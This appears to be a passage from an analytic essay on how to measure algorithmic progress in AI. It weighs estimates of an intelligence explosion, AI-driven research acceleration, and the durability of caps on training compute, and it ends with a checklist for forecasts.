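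Kaplan's statement is also about a later period than Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, which ends in 2023 and covers only pretraining loss. Scaling the Transformer could explain much of the progress up to 2023 even if reinforcement learning and better data explain most of the progress since then.

Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. This matters for every rate of algorithmic progress based on published models. If an analyst compares two models released two years apart and overestimates only the newer one's compute by a factor of 3, the estimated yearly rate will be too low by a factor of √3, about 1.7.

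### Could automated research speed up progress without more training compute?

Some researchers think that AI systems able to do AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI, without much growth in computing hardware. In the usual model, this depends on the returns to research, r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

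If r is 2, doubling the total research effort makes methods four times as efficient. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, but diminishing returns gradually slow it when r is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

Ho suggests two opposing corrections to estimates of r. Several estimates use the historical rate of 3-fold a year. Replacing it with 10-fold would raise r by a factor of log 10/log 3, or 2.1, if the growth in research inputs stayed the same. But these estimates also credit research effort with gains that came from larger training runs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r. The two corrections would then almost cancel out, though both numbers are guesses.

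Ho now considers an explosion less likely than before but does not rule it out, because researchers might find many scale-invariant innovations, or a few whose gains grow very quickly with compute. Ho doubts that such innovations are easy to find, since human researchers would probably have found them already if they were. Ho still puts the probability of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year at about 15 percent.

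James Tillman, writing for Forethought in August 2026, argues that scale dependence could make an intelligence explosion either less or more likely. Accounting for it lowers the estimate of past progress, because in the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, holding compute constant lengthens the doubling time for efficiency from about 7 months to 13. Nearly all the progress at constant compute came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and a single event is a poor guide to how often similar inventions will appear.

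However, larger budgets may also make new innovations possible. Tillman compares these to separate pools of ideas that become available as compute grows. An intelligence explosion that began with training runs at 10^32 FLOP might draw on ideas that do not work at 10^27, and those ideas could be more or less productive than earlier ones. This argument makes past rates less informative but gives little indication of what the future rate will be.

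Davidson replied in November 2026 that the downward correction is probably small. Its size depends on how much compute grew between the two sets of methods. In a made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the measured gain is about 3.3-fold. If the company instead uses its 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the resulting model, so the gain is 2.5-fold. On a log scale, the correction reduces the rate of progress by about a quarter.

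The correction also depends on the innovation. Tripling the budget raises the gain from a mixture of experts by only about 11 percent, according to Tian and colleagues' formula. The same increase would raise a new invention's gain by about 50 percent if that gain grew as quickly as the Transformer's gain over the LSTM did. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the results of training new methods with the previous year's compute.

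Better data might avoid the bottleneck. Ho suggests that AI researchers might produce an explosion just by building better environments for reinforcement learning, though gains from data could also depend on scale. Some gains from data shrink as compute grows, as Mohri and colleagues found for filtering, so a freeze on training compute would preserve them.

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that data improvements will become harder once AI surpasses human experts. Until then, developers can filter existing text or pay experts to demonstrate a task. After that, AI systems will have to create better examples than people can provide, which takes scarce compute. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating, because the extra difficulty would apply about equally to every later step. For example, if each step would have been quicker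 than the one before, that would still be true if every step took 50 percent longer. The argument fails if data become steadily harder to improve.

Evidence about the current effect of AI on research is hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal company data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica's summary of the findings, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on the analysis.

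Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below 50 percent after accounting for growth in research compute. In one of Tadepalli's models, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the pace would take 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stayed fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubled.

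A third explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's did in late 2025. If both companies sped up once for the same reason, forecasters should not expect the pace to keep doubling.

The disagreement has practical consequences. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy requires both a doubling of the pace of progress and a plausible case that AI, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, caused it.

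### How long would a cap on training compute hold?

Some proposals for slowing AI development would cap the compute that anyone may use to train a model. Better methods weaken such a cap over time. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach with today's methods, and governments cap training runs at 10^24. A training run under the cap could reach the capability once methods have improved 100-fold. If methods improve by a factor of a each year, that takes log 100/log a years.

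| Yearly rate (a) | Basis | Years until the capability comes within the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Patel and Han's small experiments | 10.2 |
| 3 | Historical trend in pretraining | 4.2 |
| 3.5 | Time horizons | 3.7 |
| 10 | Ho's best guess | 2.0 |
| 16 to 60 | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 1.7 to 1.1 |

The catch-up rates seem the most relevant, but they partly reflect training on the outputs of stronger models. Under an effective cap, developers could still learn from existing models but would have no new, larger ones to learn from.

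Tillman discusses a proposed international agreement that would set the cap at 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters cite the 3-fold rate, which strengthens the case for also restricting algorithmic research. They acknowledge that such restrictions would be controversial. Tillman argues that the 3-fold rate is too high if much of that progress depended on growing compute. In that case, the cap would remain effective for longer, and governments would have less need to restrict research.

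The opposite problem arises when compute keeps growing. *AI 2040*, another proposal that Tillman examines, would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Tillman thinks algorithmic progress would be difficult to slow under these conditions, because scale-dependent innovations become more obvious as compute budgets grow. Even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's budgets, so researchers who had missed the Transformer would soon notice its advantage.

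Kaplan's figures also affect plans that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN worries that if frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, developers may soon be able to train dangerous models on chips that nobody monitors. This is a particular problem for Plan A, a proposal to publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that every sufficiently large cluster is monitored. A commenter replied that the most dangerous capabilities may still require more compute. For example, if Anthropic's Fable 5.0 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are 3 times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP.

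Who benefits from a new algorithm depends on how its gain changes with compute. In Davidson's hypothetical mixture-of-experts example, a developer with 10^20 FLOP gains only 10 percent, while one with 10^25 gains a factor of 4, so publishing the method would widen the gap between them. A scale-invariant method would help both by the same factor, and publishing it could let the smaller developer reach an existing capability with the compute it has.

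Sorting innovations in this way requires tests at several compute budgets. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* classified some algorithms partly by whether they had appeared only in the largest models. This is weak evidence because small developers may avoid a method for other reasons, such as the memory it needs.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based instead on pretraining loss and other measures. A limit on loss does not weaken as pretraining methods improve, because a more efficient method reaches the same limit with less compute. But it does not cover reinforcement learning, and Anthropic warns that it could lead developers to rely more on that stage, which might be more dangerous.

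Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. In their example, the share falls from 66 to 20 percent. This would slow both the experiments that lead to new methods and the training of larger models. Tadepalli's analysis supports such limits because it attributes more of Anthropic's acceleration to research compute.

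Official forecasts also need to account for these differences. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that improvements increasingly come from post-training, and say that progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. The historical 3-fold rate describes only pretraining during a period of rapid compute growth. An official forecast based on this rate alone would omit much of the recent progress and provide no basis for choosing among these three outcomes.

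### What a forecast should state

- **The reference algorithm.** A forecast of next year's progress should normally measure gains against last year's methods, not against LSTMs.
- **The compute path.** The forecast should give separate assumptions for training runs and experiments, and say how the algorithmic rate would change if either stopped growing. It should also say whether the training total includes reinforcement learning.
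- **The treatment of data.** Readers need to know whether the rate includes better data, and whether the compute total includes the work of generating synthetic data.
- **The range.** Small differences in a yearly rate compound quickly. If progress continued for three years at one end of Ho's 80 percent interval or the other, the total gain would be 8-fold or 125,000-fold.
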